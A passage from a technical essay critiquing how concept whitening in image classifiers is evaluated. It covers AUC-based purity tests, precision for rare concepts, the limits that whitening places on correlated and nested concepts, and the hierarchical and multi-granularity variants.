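The test was harder for the concept vectors. Chen and colleagues fitted the "airplane" vector to separate airplane crops from random scene photographs, then tested it on separating airplane crops from crops of other objects. A classifier can do well on the first task partly by distinguishing close-ups from scenes, which doesn't help with the second.

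The "airplane" axis has a similar flaw, since its layer is centred on scene photographs, but the other named axes limit its effect. Seven perpendicular axes can't all point in the direction that close-ups share, because the squares of their cosines with any one direction add up to at most 1 and so average at most 1/7. A vector fitted on its own has no such limit. The test therefore favours concepts that share a layer with others, whether or not the layer whitens its activations.

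A fairer baseline would fit each concept vector against crops of other objects. In a frozen network, an axis for a single concept ranks pictures exactly as a least-squares probe does, so part of the published gap may well come from the choice of negative examples rather than whitening.

### Perpendicular concepts and separable concepts

Chen and colleagues credit the higher purity to the near-perpendicular directions that whitening and alignment give to different concepts. Their evidence is the comparison of similarities in ResNet18's 16th layer. Let d_pq be the average cosine similarity between a picture of concept p and a picture of concept q, and let d_pp be the average within concept p. Their measure of separability is the ratio

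d_pq / √(d_pp d_qq),

which is lower when concepts are better separated.

Let u_p be the average of the activation vectors of concept p's pictures, each vector first scaled to length 1. The average of all the cosines between p and q is then u_p · u_q, so this ratio is the cosine of the angle between u_p and u_q. The table gives the averages over pairs of different concepts, with the angle that corresponds to each average ratio.

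| Network | Similarity between concepts | Ratio | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 | 20° |
| Standard, with an added loss for classifying the concepts | 0.74 | 0.85 | 32° |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 | 70° |

Dividing the similarity by the ratio gives a rough within-concept similarity of 0.79 in the standard network, 0.87 with the added loss and 0.14 with concept whitening. So the added loss lowered the ratio only by making pictures of the same concept more similar. With concept whitening, even two airplane pictures have little similarity across the whole layer.

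Pictures of different concepts stayed similar because the added loss depended only on the first seven units, one for each concept, whereas cosine similarity is computed from all 512. Suppose every picture has the same component of length 5 spread over the other 505 units, plus the value 3 on its own concept's unit and 0 on the other six. The highest of the seven units then identifies every picture's concept correctly, but the cosine similarity between pictures of two different concepts is 25/(25 + 9) = 0.74, which happens to match the measured average. The added loss doesn't penalize the shared component, so it doesn't cause training to shrink it.

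Perpendicular directions don't guarantee that an axis ranks pictures correctly either. Two concepts can have perpendicular average directions while individual pictures scatter so widely that many pictures of airplanes score below pictures of beds on the "airplane" axis.

Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is "crucial for representing pure concepts". Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that whitening makes the directions of different concepts much closer to perpendicular than a classification loss does. They left the network with the added classification loss out of the AUC comparison, although it was trained directly to tell the concepts apart and might have scored just as well.

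### What a high AUC means for a rare concept

Someone who uses the "airplane" unit as a detector has to choose a threshold and will want to know the detector's precision, which is the share of pictures scoring above the threshold that show airplanes. Unlike the AUC, precision depends on how common airplanes are.

Take a unit with an AUC of 0.98, and suppose that the scores of airplane pictures and of other pictures both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the two means are d standard deviations apart, then

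AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.98 gives d = 2.90. A threshold that catches 90% of airplane pictures lies 1.28 standard deviations below their mean, which is 1.62 above the mean of the other pictures. About 5.2% of the other pictures still exceed it.

If 1 picture in 80 shows an airplane, a collection of 8,000 pictures has 100 with airplanes and 7,900 without. The unit's activation exceeds the threshold for 90 of the pictures with airplanes and about 413 of those without, so only 18% of the pictures above the threshold show an airplane. If half of the pictures showed airplanes, the same unit would have a precision of 95% at the same threshold.

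The same calculation shows roughly what the AUCs measured at layer 16 imply for a concept that appears in 1 of every 80 pictures. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so the last two columns are only a guide.

| Unit | AUC | Other pictures above the threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.993 | 1.4% | 45% |
| The example above | 0.980 | 5.2% | 18% |
| Person | 0.966 | 9.7% | 11% |
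| Bed | 0.906 | 28% | 4% |

With a stricter threshold that catches only half of the airplanes, the unit's precision in the example rises to about 77%. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall, the share of airplanes caught. In the example it is about 0.67, which reflects the false alarms much better than the AUC of 0.98. It uses only the same scores and labels as the AUC.

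Some later work measures purity in this stricter way. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) evaluate descriptions of features in language models in *FADE*, where "purity" means average precision. They found that many descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 had low purity despite high scores on a common test, in which another language model predicts a feature's activations from its description. Purity was even lower among the top 10% of features on that test than in the whole sample.

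The gap between ranking and detection also appears in scene classifiers. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports that a unit labelled "Bedroom" was active on 97.6% of bedroom pictures, but also on 63.4% of other pictures. Its average activation was 4.7 on bedrooms and 1.2 elsewhere, a difference far too large to be chance. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence of precision. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes giving users an error margin with each label, defined as the likelihood that a picture shows the concept when the unit fires.

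### Units that respond to two things

The AUC can also stay high when half of a unit's activity comes from pictures that don't show its concept. For example, a unit might fire at full strength on airplanes and whales, each in 0.5% of pictures, and be silent otherwise. Every airplane picture then scores the same as every whale picture and higher than all the others, so the AUC for "airplane" is 0.9975 even though half of the pictures that activate the unit show whales.

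In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use this kind of case to test the measures themselves. They start with a label that fits a unit and randomly delete half of the label's positive examples, which makes the label too narrow. A sound measure should then give a lower score. They also run the reverse test, adding false positive examples until the label covers twice as many inputs.

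They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models. The version of AUC that Chen and colleagues use detects labels that are too broad but often misses ones that are too narrow. For a unit that perfectly matches a concept present in 1% of inputs, deleting half of the labels lowers this AUC by only 0.0025. On real units, the same deletion lowered it by more than 0.001 in only 53% of cases. Intersection over union and Pearson correlation passed both tests. Average precision, as Puri and colleagues use it, also did well unless the concept was present in about half of the inputs.

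Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. When a concept appears in half of the inputs, deleting half of its labels lowers the AUC by 0.17, which is easy to notice.

AUC did slightly better than correlation in one setting that resembles concept whitening. Oikarinen and colleagues also used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a concept in a bottleneck model for birds, and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On this test AUC scored 0.896 and correlation 0.888, where 1 is perfect. Over all their settings, however, correlation did better, at 0.88 against 0.76.

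### The choice of negative examples

An AUC depends on which pictures count as "something else". In the COCO test these were crops of 79 other kinds of object, most of which look nothing like an airplane. One of the 79 is "kite". If each kind supplied equally many crops, an axis could rank every kite above every airplane and still have an AUC of 78/79, or 0.987, provided it ranked every airplane above all the other crops. A high average over all 79 kinds is therefore weak evidence that the axis separates airplanes from the kinds most similar to them. Chen and colleagues report that their network distinguished "bus" from "car", but their evidence is the pictures that most activated each axis, not an AUC for that pair.

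*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests similar cases separately. It scores descriptions of language-model features twice, once using random text on which the feature is inactive and once using text on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires. An equivalent test for an "airplane" axis would report its AUC against kites and birds alone.

Some of the negative examples may also be wrong, which would make an axis look less pure than it is. A crop labelled "bed" can contain a person, and the one-against-79 test then counts a high score on the "person" axis as a mistake. Chen and colleagues show elsewhere that a picture of a person in bed scores high on both axes, as it should.

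Testing an axis on cropped images can make it look better than it will be in use. A crop shows one object filling the frame, while the scene classifier works on whole photographs, where an airplane may be small. In the earlier example of a 4 by 4 feature map, a small airplane that produces the value 8 in one pooling window scores 2 after max-pooling and averaging, while an airplane that produces 8 in all four windows scores 8. A threshold chosen on crops could easily miss the small one. Whole photographs also include different negative examples, such as runways without airplanes.

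Labels can also depend on the test collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the collection many times and gives each unit a set of possible concepts instead of a single one. Concept whitening fixes the label in advance, but resampling the test pictures in the same way would show how much the AUC varies. Chen and colleagues do a limited version of this by splitting their test set into five parts and reporting the spread. All five parts consist of COCO crops, so the spread doesn't show how the AUC would change on whole scenes.

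### Judging an axis by its top ten pictures

Chen and colleagues also show the ten scene photographs that most activate each axis. At the 16th layer, the top photographs for "airplane", "bed" and "person" all fit their labels. For more general concepts, such as "cold", "moist/damp", "metal" and "wood", these photographs are the main evidence that the axes work.

If a unit's top ten pictures all show its concept, that is weak evidence that the unit responds to little else. Under the same assumptions, the unit with an AUC of 0.98 would have an average of only about 0.1 wrong pictures in its top ten from the collection of 8,000, so a viewer would usually see ten airplanes. But 82% of the pictures above the 90% threshold would show something else. Even for a unit with an AUC of 0.906, like the "bed" axis, about seven of the top ten pictures would show the concept.

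Top pictures are more informative when they don't seem to match the axis's concept. Chen and colleagues found slats and wood textures on the "bench" axis, and tents on the "umbrella" axis. They explain that an axis may respond to similar-looking things when the scene photographs don't contain the concept itself. This is consistent with a high AUC for "umbrella", because the AUC comes from COCO crops, which include few tents, if any. But the unit's name would mislead someone who took it literally while looking at scene photographs.

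The pictures that activate a unit most are also a poor guide to how broad its label should be. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a unit that fires only on cats and dogs. Every top picture would fit the label "animal", although the unit does not respond to bears or flamingos. In their tests, doubling the number of positive labels at random never lowered a score based only on the inputs that activate a unit most.

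A unit can respond to different things at different activation strengths. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples all contain a tennis ball. At lower activations, it responds mostly to green surfaces and court-like line markings, often with no visible ball. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a tennis-ball detector. *Circuit Insights* (2025) finds a similar problem in language models, where a feature's description depends on which of its activation patterns supplies the top examples. One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *DECODE* (2026), for instance, takes five activating examples from each of four levels of strength.

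Even a sample of this kind contains only inputs that activate the unit, so it can't show which inputs the unit misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses in sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into many features that are each active on few inputs. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, only 82 (about 6%) were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 by a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain the misses, because human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

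Cost is a major reason researchers rely on top examples. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a follow-up study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), estimates that having three people check one label against every picture in a standard test collection would cost about $600. Raters also make mistakes, and the study measured an error rate of 13%. If 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of the 10 and wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990.

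The study instead shows raters the pictures most likely to affect the result, corrects for the uneven sampling, and combines the ratings with a model's estimate of whether the concept is present. This lowers the cost to $0.72 per label. The researchers used this approach to test labels from five automatic methods over the whole range of activations. The average correlation between label and activation was only 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method. They think one reason is that most of the methods use only the inputs that activate a unit most, and so produce labels that are too specific.

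Those labels described units that nobody had trained to match a concept, so the figures don't apply to concept whitening. The method could still be used there, and would make it practical to check an "airplane" axis on the whole scene photographs that the network classifies.

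## Concepts that overlap or contain one another

A concept whitening layer makes every pair of axes uncorrelated over the training data, but the concepts people want to name are often correlated. Airplanes usually appear with sky, and every picture of a Fuji apple is also a picture of an apple. If a user assigns an axis to each concept in such a pair, at least one axis can't match its concept exactly, however long the network trains.

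### The cost of uncorrelated axes

Let x₁ and x₂ be exact measures of two concepts, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation ρ above 0. The correlation of two such variables is the cosine of the angle between them, so the concepts are separated by an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. The two axes are uncorrelated, so the angle between them is 90°. Call the angle between each axis and its own concept α₁ and α₂. Going from the first axis to its concept, on to the second concept and then to the second axis covers at least the 90° between the axes:

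α₁ + θ + α₂ ≥ 90°.

If both axes are equally close to their concepts, each angle is at least 45° − θ/2. The correlation of an axis with its own concept is then at most

cos(45° − θ/2) = (√(1+ρ) + √(1−ρ))/2.

The axes reach this limit only if they lie in the same plane as the two concepts, one on either side. Each axis is then 45° + θ/2 away from the other concept, and its correlation with that concept is

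cos(45° + θ/2) = (√(1+ρ) − √(1−ρ))/2.

For ρ = 0.8, the two values are 0.89 and 0.45. The argument holds for a layer of any size, so adding free axes doesn't raise the limit.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer prove a version of this result for any number of variables in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015). Let P be the matrix of correlations between the original variables. When whitening keeps each new variable as close as possible to its original, the correlations between the original and whitened variables are the entries of P^(1/2). For two variables, these entries are the two values above. They also show that the squared correlations of one original variable with all the whitened ones add to 1. At ρ = 0.8, 80% of the variance of "airplane" is therefore on its own axis and 20% is on the "sky" axis.

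The two axes need not lose the same amount of correlation with their concepts. Cholesky whitening, another method that Kessy and colleagues compare, leaves one variable unchanged and builds the second axis from the part of the other variable that is uncorrelated with the first. The second axis then has a correlation of √(1−ρ²) with its own concept, where ρ is the correlation between the two concepts.

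| Correlation between the concepts | Equal treatment: axis with its own concept | Equal treatment: axis with the other concept | If the first axis is exact: second axis with its own concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The cost is small for moderate correlations and grows quickly for strong ones.

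### What a distorted axis looks like

Suppose that half of the pictures in a collection show an airplane and half show sky, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, and that the earlier layers measure both concepts perfectly. If the two concepts are treated equally, the score on the "airplane" axis is 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂, where x₁ measures airplane and x₂ measures sky, so the unit subtracts sky from airplane.

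| The picture shows | Share of pictures | Score on the "airplane" axis | Score on the "sky" axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane and sky | 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Airplane only | 5% | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Sky only | 5% | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

A picture of an airplane in a hangar scores three times as high as one of an airplane in the sky, and a picture of an empty sky scores lower than one with neither an airplane nor sky. Yet every picture with an airplane scores higher than every picture without one, so the axis has a perfect AUC. The limit applies to correlation, and a purity test based on ranking can fail to detect the distortion. In a real network the ranking would probably be worse too, because subtracting one imperfect measurement from another adds their errors.

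How much overlap matters depends on how common the concepts are. If 1% of the scene photographs show an airplane, 40% show sky, and every airplane comes with sky, the correlation between the two concepts is only 0.12. With a correlation that low, each axis can still have a correlation above 0.99 with its own concept. Two concepts are highly correlated only if they are about equally common and nearly always appear together, such as "bed" and "pillow" in a collection of bedroom photographs.

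The alignment objective also gives more weight to rarer concepts. Suppose the examples of a concept are a random sample of the pictures that show it, and the layer measures the concept exactly. If the concept appears in a share p of pictures, the mean of its whitened activations lies √((1−p)/p) from the centre. This distance is 9.9 for a concept in 1% of pictures and 1.2 for one in 40%. Because the objective adds up the scores of these means, the rarer concept has more influence on the rotation, and the common one ends up less well aligned with its axis.

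### A concept inside another concept

Nested concepts cause a further problem, because a broad concept can be the exact sum of its parts. Suppose that Fuji, Melrose and Golden apples each appear in 5% of the pictures, never together, and that there are no other apples. The correlation between "apple" and each variety is then 0.55. If the user names all four concepts, the layer needs four uncorrelated axes. But the concepts vary in only three dimensions, because the three varieties determine whether a picture shows an apple.

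The fourth dimension has to come from something else in the pictures. If the axes are chosen to maximise the sum of the four correlations, each variety's axis has a correlation of 0.90 with its variety, but the "apple" axis has a correlation of only 0.73 with "apple". About 47% of the variance of the "apple" axis comes from the extra dimension, which is unrelated to apples. A user could avoid this by naming only the three varieties, whose axes would then be almost exact, and adding their scores to measure "apple".

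Whitening also makes related concepts less similar relative to unrelated ones. For example, the difference between fruits and weeds might account for a variance of 9 along one direction in a layer, and the difference between apple varieties for a variance of 1 along another. Variation among pictures of the same class adds 1 in each direction. Whitening scales the total variances, 10 and 2, down to 1, so the class differences now account for 0.9 and 0.5. The variance due to the fruit–weed difference was nine times that due to the difference between varieties, and is now less than twice as large. If all pictures of a class had identical activations and the classes were equally common, whitening would place every class at the same distance from every other, so Fuji apples would be as far from Melrose apples as from weeds.

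*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested 120 pairs of mathematical concepts in which one concept contains the other, using whitened activations from two language models. It measured the cosine between the broader concept's vector and the step from that vector to the narrower concept's. This cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts and −0.71 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. If the two concepts' vectors are equally long, their cosine similarity is therefore only about 0.1. Ratios computed from the vectors were also close to chance at detecting containment, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.57. The models were not trained with concept whitening, but the results suggest that the geometry of a whitened space is a poor guide to which concepts are related.

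### Blocks of related axes

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that complete decorrelation "might be too strong for some tasks", and gave airplane and sky as their example. They suggested choosing several general topics that are uncorrelated with one another, and representing the concepts within each topic by several units that may be correlated. The matrix of correlations between units would then have blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

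*Compositional Concepts* gives some support for this arrangement. It observes that concepts from different attributes, such as "blue" and "cube", have roughly perpendicular representations, while concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "green", do not. A block for colour and another for shape would fit that pattern.

Blocks only help if correlated concepts share one, and concepts that appear together may not belong to the same category. Someone sorting concepts by kind would put "airplane" with vehicles and "sky" with landscape, so their axes would remain uncorrelated. To solve Chen and colleagues' example, the user would have to group concepts by how often they appear in the same pictures.

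Two later methods build relationships between concepts into the layer. Both keep the whitening complete and the rotation orthogonal, so they differ from the 2020 block design and are still subject to the limit on correlated concepts.

### Adding a family tree to the objective

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) arranges the concepts in a tree. For example, "Apple" is the parent of "Fuji" and "Melrose". Concepts with the same parent are siblings, and concepts whose parents are siblings are cousins.

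The first change is to the alignment objective. Let m_i be the average whitened activation for concept i, as before, and N_i the number of its children. The new objective adds a second term for each parent:

Σ_i [ q_iᵀm_i + (1/N_i) Σ_c q_cᵀm_i ],

where c runs over the children of i. Pictures of apples should therefore score high on the "apple" axis and also, with less weight, on the axis of every variety.

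This second term works against purity. If three varieties are equally common, the apple average is the mean of the three variety averages. The objective then pulls the "Fuji" axis towards 10/9 of the Fuji average plus 1/9 of each of the other two, which slightly rewards the axis for responding to Melrose and Golden apples.

Unlike the formula, the published algorithm uses the child's own pictures instead of the parent's, though it still divides by the number of children. In that version, a picture of a Melrose apple is never used to align the "Fuji" axis, and the alignment step differs from plain concept whitening only in how much weight some concepts get. It is unclear which version produced the results.

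The second change is an extra loss on the distances between pictures. Write d for the distance between two pictures' activations. For siblings, the loss is

max(0, m_B − d(picture, sibling)),

which is zero once the two pictures are at least m_B apart. For cousins, it is

max(0, d(picture, sibling) − d(picture, cousin) + m_C),

which is zero once the sibling is closer than the cousin by at least m_C. Together they keep Fuji and Melrose apples apart, but closer to each other than either is to a cousin.

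Rotating a space leaves all distances in it unchanged, so changing Q can't reduce this loss, and training has to change the layers that produce the activations instead. Plain concept whitening never trains those layers on concept information, so the distance loss departs further from the original method than the new alignment term does.

### Tests on farm images

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 9,173 farm images from 21 classes, including apple varieties, other fruits and weeds, and used those classes as the concepts. They set aside 64 training images of each class to align the axes and trained ResNet classifiers on the rest.

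They report several failures of plain concept whitening on similar classes:

- In a two-dimensional map of the activations, images of each class formed small groups, but the three apple varieties were scattered among the other fruits.
- At the 4th layer, the five images that most activated the "Apple-Melrose" axis were all weeds. The top five for "Snake Weed" showed other kinds of weed. Such mismatches continued until the 8th layer.
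- In a plot of similarity to "Melrose" against similarity to "Fuji", nearly all images gathered in the Melrose corner, whatever they showed. A similar thing happened with the weeds "Snake Weed" and "Parkinsonia".

The tree-based method placed the apple varieties together on the map, near strawberries, oranges and mangoes and far from the weeds. The top images at the 4th layer matched their concepts better, and the similarity plots separated the classes better. For the broad pair "Weed" and "Apple", this required the distance loss, because the new alignment objective alone left the images spread out. An image of snake weed also had its highest activations on both "Weed" and "Snake Weed", which is the desired result for a tree of concepts.

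This evidence is limited to maps, plots and top images, with no AUC for any axis. The distance loss also trains the network to put siblings closer together than cousins, so a map showing this mostly confirms that the training worked. Mismatched images in an early layer are not specific to similar concepts, since Chen and colleagues' early axes also responded to colour and texture.

The classification results show no clear difference in accuracy between the methods. Over five runs with ResNet50, Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.25 ± 3.93% for plain concept whitening, 69.30 ± 3.75% with the new alignment objective, and 69.49 ± 3.20% with the distance loss as well. The largest difference is 0.24 percentage points. Its standard error would be about 1.2 points if the number after the ± is a variance, as they describe it, or about 2.3 if it is a standard deviation. Both are much larger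 than the difference itself, so the runs could easily have missed a change of one or two points.

### Groups of axes with room for unnamed concepts

Dai and colleagues need labelled examples for every axis in their tree. Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening, a variant by Barton and colleagues, also accepts pictures with only a broad label, such as "beak" without the type of beak. It gives each broad concept a group of axes. The group for "beak" might contain one axis for "long beak", one for "short beak" and one or more free axes for unlabelled types.

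A picture with a detailed label raises the score on its assigned axis, as in plain concept whitening. A picture with only a broad label follows a winner-takes-all rule, in which the alignment step raises its score on whichever axis in the group already responds to it most. The objective is the sum of the two parts,

Σ_j q_jᵀm_j + λ Σ_S average of max_{j in S} q_jᵀw,

where j runs over the labelled axes in the first part, S runs over the groups, w is the whitened activation vector of a picture with only the broad label, and λ sets the weight of such pictures.

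Suppose a bird's blue nape scores 0.3 on the "black nape" axis, 0.1 on "red nape" and 0.5 on the free axis. Only the free axis turns towards it, because that axis has the highest score. The next blue nape is then more likely to score highest there too, so the free axis can gradually specialise in blue napes. But the outcome can depend on where the axes start. If the first blue napes score highest on "black nape", the same rule turns that axis towards blue, and only the pictures labelled "black nape" turn it back.

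The rule also does less to separate the groups than one might expect. It rewards a nape picture for scoring high on one of the nape axes but, like the plain objective, doesn't penalize it for scoring high on a belly axis.

### The blue-nape test

Barton and colleagues tested whether a free axis would learn a concept without labels for it. They trained a bird classifier with a group of axes for nape colour, four labelled black, green, red and white, and one left free. They then added pictures of blue napes to the broad "nape colour" set without labelling them as blue.

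In the model with the layer in the 7th position, the eight pictures that most activated the free axis showed napes of a consistent colour that matched none of the four labelled colours. Barton and colleagues conclude that the method isolated blue napes. The labelled axes also mostly retrieved the right colours, although several top pictures for "green nape" showed birds in front of green leaves.

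This result is encouraging for the winner-takes-all rule, but the test was easy because blue was the only colour without an axis and one axis was free. Eight top pictures are also weak evidence of the free axis's purity, which the researchers could have measured by using the withheld blue labels afterwards to compute an AUC.

A harder test would withhold several colours and provide several free axes. In an exploratory experiment, Barton and colleagues trained models with more than one free axis in each group. Training remained stable, with accuracies of 73.8% to 75.7% across the eight positions of the layer, but they don't report which concepts the free axes represented.

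### Purity with grouped axes

The main experiments used two sets of bird concepts, a small one with 9 detailed concepts in two groups (eyes and napes) and a large one with 36 in nine groups. For scene photographs, the small set had 20 detailed concepts in two groups and the large set had 38 in four, such as animals, food and sports equipment. The researchers always cropped the concept pictures to the relevant object or body part.

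On the large bird set, with the layer in the 7th position of a ResNet18, the grouped axes had an average AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.670 for plain concept whitening. The advantage held at all eight positions for birds, but for scenes it was largest at the first position and mostly disappeared in deeper layers. Barton and colleagues attribute this difference to the concepts, since the colours of a bird's nape, back, belly and throat are easy to confuse, while plain concept whitening already separates animals from food.

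The grouped axes also had higher average AUCs than a concept bottleneck model that used the same network and concepts. The averages were 0.80 against 0.69 on the small bird set, 0.82 against 0.77 on the large one, and 0.86 against 0.73 and 0.87 against 0.78 in the two scene comparisons. This is surprising, because only the bottleneck model trains its earlier layers on the concept labels. The bottleneck sat at one inner layer of a ResNet18, so the comparison may not carry over to bottleneck models built in the usual way.

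### Two purity figures for one setting

Barton and colleagues report much lower values in a separate table for what look like the same models. That table lists an unmasked AUC, which counts all other concepts as negatives, and a masked AUC, which compares a concept only with others in its group. The table below shows both AUCs and the purity from the comparison with the bottleneck model, all for ResNet18.

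| Concept set | Purity in the comparison | Unmasked AUC | Masked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, small | 0.80 | 0.691 | 0.834 |
| Birds, large | 0.82 | 0.616 | 0.865 |
| Scenes, small | 0.86 | 0.759 | 0.861 |
| Scenes, large | 0.87 | 0.758 | 0.887 |

Barton and colleagues define purity with all other pictures as negatives, which seems to be the same measure as the unmasked AUC. But for the large bird set, with the layer in the 7th position in both cases, the two figures are 0.822 and 0.616. Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference. The purity values are closer to the masked column in all four rows, so the comparison may have used negatives from the same group only. The two evaluations may also have used different training runs or test pictures.

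The main result depends on whether the 0.822 and the 0.670 for plain concept whitening come from the same procedure. If they do, the grouped axes are clearly purer by that measure. If only the 0.822 is a masked value, the fair comparison is 0.616 against 0.670, and plain concept whitening does better.

The masked values are also less reassuring than they look. Concepts in the same group are normally the hardest to tell apart, so comparing each concept only with others in its group should lower the AUC. Instead, the AUC rises from 0.616 to 0.865, which means that most of the errors involve other groups. The large bird set has about four concepts in each group, so a typical concept is tested against 3 from its own group and 32 from elsewhere. If each concept supplied equally many crops, an AUC of 0.865 against the 3 and 0.616 overall would imply about 0.59 against the 32. A "white nape" axis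 with these scores could separate white napes from red ones, but would be little better than chance at separating them from white bellies or striped wings. Some of these errors may come from the crops, since a picture of a bird's throat can easily include its nape.

I think the gain from masking suggests that the groups do not work as intended, although Barton and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they do. If each group responded only to its own body part, masking would make little difference.

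They also argue that masking isn't well defined for plain concept whitening, because its axes have no groups. But comparing white napes only with other napes requires just labels, so the test would work on any axis. Barton and colleagues highlight the rise from 0.616 to 0.865 on their poster too, but without the matching figures for plain concept whitening, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to the grouping.

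On scenes, the axes were purest in the layer at the 8th position, but accuracy also fell most there. The 3rd and 4th positions preserved accuracy best. When the researchers chose the position for accuracy rather than purity, grouped axes slightly improved the accuracy of ResNet50 and DenseNet161 on birds, and lowered the accuracy of every network they tried on scenes by less than 2%.

### Letting the scores stay correlated

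The limit described at the start of this section comes from requiring uncorrelated scores, which is stricter than requiring perpendicular directions. In the earlier two-unit layer, the units are perpendicular axes by construction, but their activations have a correlation of 0.6. Perpendicular directions give uncorrelated scores only after whitening. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds concept vectors in a trained network and then makes them more nearly perpendicular without whitening the layer, so their scores can stay correlated. A bottleneck model has neither constraint, so both of its units can match their concepts exactly.

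Another option is to estimate all the concepts together, as *ConceptBasis* (2026) does by fitting one regression on all the concept labels. *ConceptBasis* argues that concept whitening aligns each axis with the average of a concept's pictures, so that an airplane axis "also captures sky". In the joint regression, pictures of sky without airplanes show what sky contributes to the activations, so the regression can separate that from the contribution of airplanes. This works only for labelled concepts, and only if the data contain enough such pictures. Near-synonyms remain a problem, and *ConceptBasis* merges them before training its directions to be closer to perpendicular.

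Tests of purity need a similar allowance for correlated concepts. Even a perfect airplane detector predicts sky, because airplanes and sky tend to appear together. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) therefore compares how well a concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how well its true labels predict them. If airplane and sky have a correlation of 0.8, a perfect airplane unit also has a correlation of 0.8 with sky. When whitening treats the two concepts equally, the best airplane axis has a correlation of only 0.45 with sky, so it carries less information about sky than the perfect unit would.

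## Whether the unit sees the concept or its usual surroundings

A unit that detects sky can do well on a purity test for airplanes. Suppose 90% of the airplane crops and 5% of the other crops contain sky, and the unit scores 1 on every crop with sky and 0 on the rest. Its AUC for "airplane" is then 0.925, higher than the 0.906 that Chen and colleagues measured for the "bed" axis at layer 16. On a test comparing airplanes in hangars with empty skies, the same unit would have an AUC of 0. Chen and colleagues report no test of this kind, but several of their other results are relevant to grounding.

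### Stand-ins in the early layers

At layer 2, the pictures ranked highest for "airplane" showed pale objects on blue, and those for "bed" had warm colours. These features tend to accompany the concept but are not the concept itself, and they change with the pooling rule.

Layer 2 could hardly do better, because each value in a feature map that early in a standard ResNet18 depends on a window only about 20 to 30 pixels wide, too small to contain most airplanes. The pooling rule then combines the windows without regard to their position. The axis can therefore respond to patches of blue and to pale edges against blue, but not to the arrangement of a pale object in the middle of a blue picture, even if most of the pictures that activate it most have that arrangement.

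Chen and colleagues also applied concept whitening at different depths and recorded the percentile rank of single pictures on the "airplane" and "bed" axes. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, but higher on "bed" in the deeper ones. A photograph of a sunset ranked high on "bed" in the early layers because of its warm colours. In deeper layers it fell on "bed" and rose on "airplane", and Chen and colleagues suggest that "perhaps the network uses the presence of skies to detect airplanes".

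The blue bed is an example of a unit becoming better grounded in its concept in deeper layers, while the sunset suggests that the "airplane" unit still relies partly on sky. But a percentile rank can exaggerate that reliance. Few scene photographs contain an airplane, so most of the pictures ranked on the "airplane" axis don't have one, and a sunset can rank high without activating the unit strongly.

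Chen and colleagues see the stand-ins as discoveries. They think an axis in an early layer reveals the simpler characteristic that the network uses to approximate a concept it can't yet represent, and that people could formally define and build on such characteristics. A sceptic would reply that the unit is mislabelled at that layer, because someone who reads "airplane" and sees a high value will expect an airplane.

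The way the method places an axis supports the sceptical reading. Nobody trained the scene classifier to recognise airplanes, so layer 2 need not approximate them. The alignment step searches for a direction in which airplane crops score high relative to the average scene photograph. The blue and white patches therefore show how the crops differ from the scenes in the colours and textures that layer 2 can measure. Later layers may or may not use that difference to recognise anything. A stand-in for airplanes still gives information about the concept dataset, and "blue with pale edges" would be an accurate label for it.

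### Covering parts of a picture

Chen and colleagues tested which part of a picture activates an axis by covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels, measuring how far the axis's activation fell, and repeating this after moving the square by 5 pixels. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ResNet18, this takes 39 positions in each direction, or 1,521 covered copies. The axis depends on the regions where covering lowers its activation most.

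At layer 2, these regions seemed to stand out only by colour and texture. At layer 12, the "horse" axis depended on parts that looked like horse legs, and the "person" axis mainly on hands and faces. At layer 16, the regions were the horse's body and the person's face. In one picture with both a book and a person, the "book" and "person" axes each depended on the right object.

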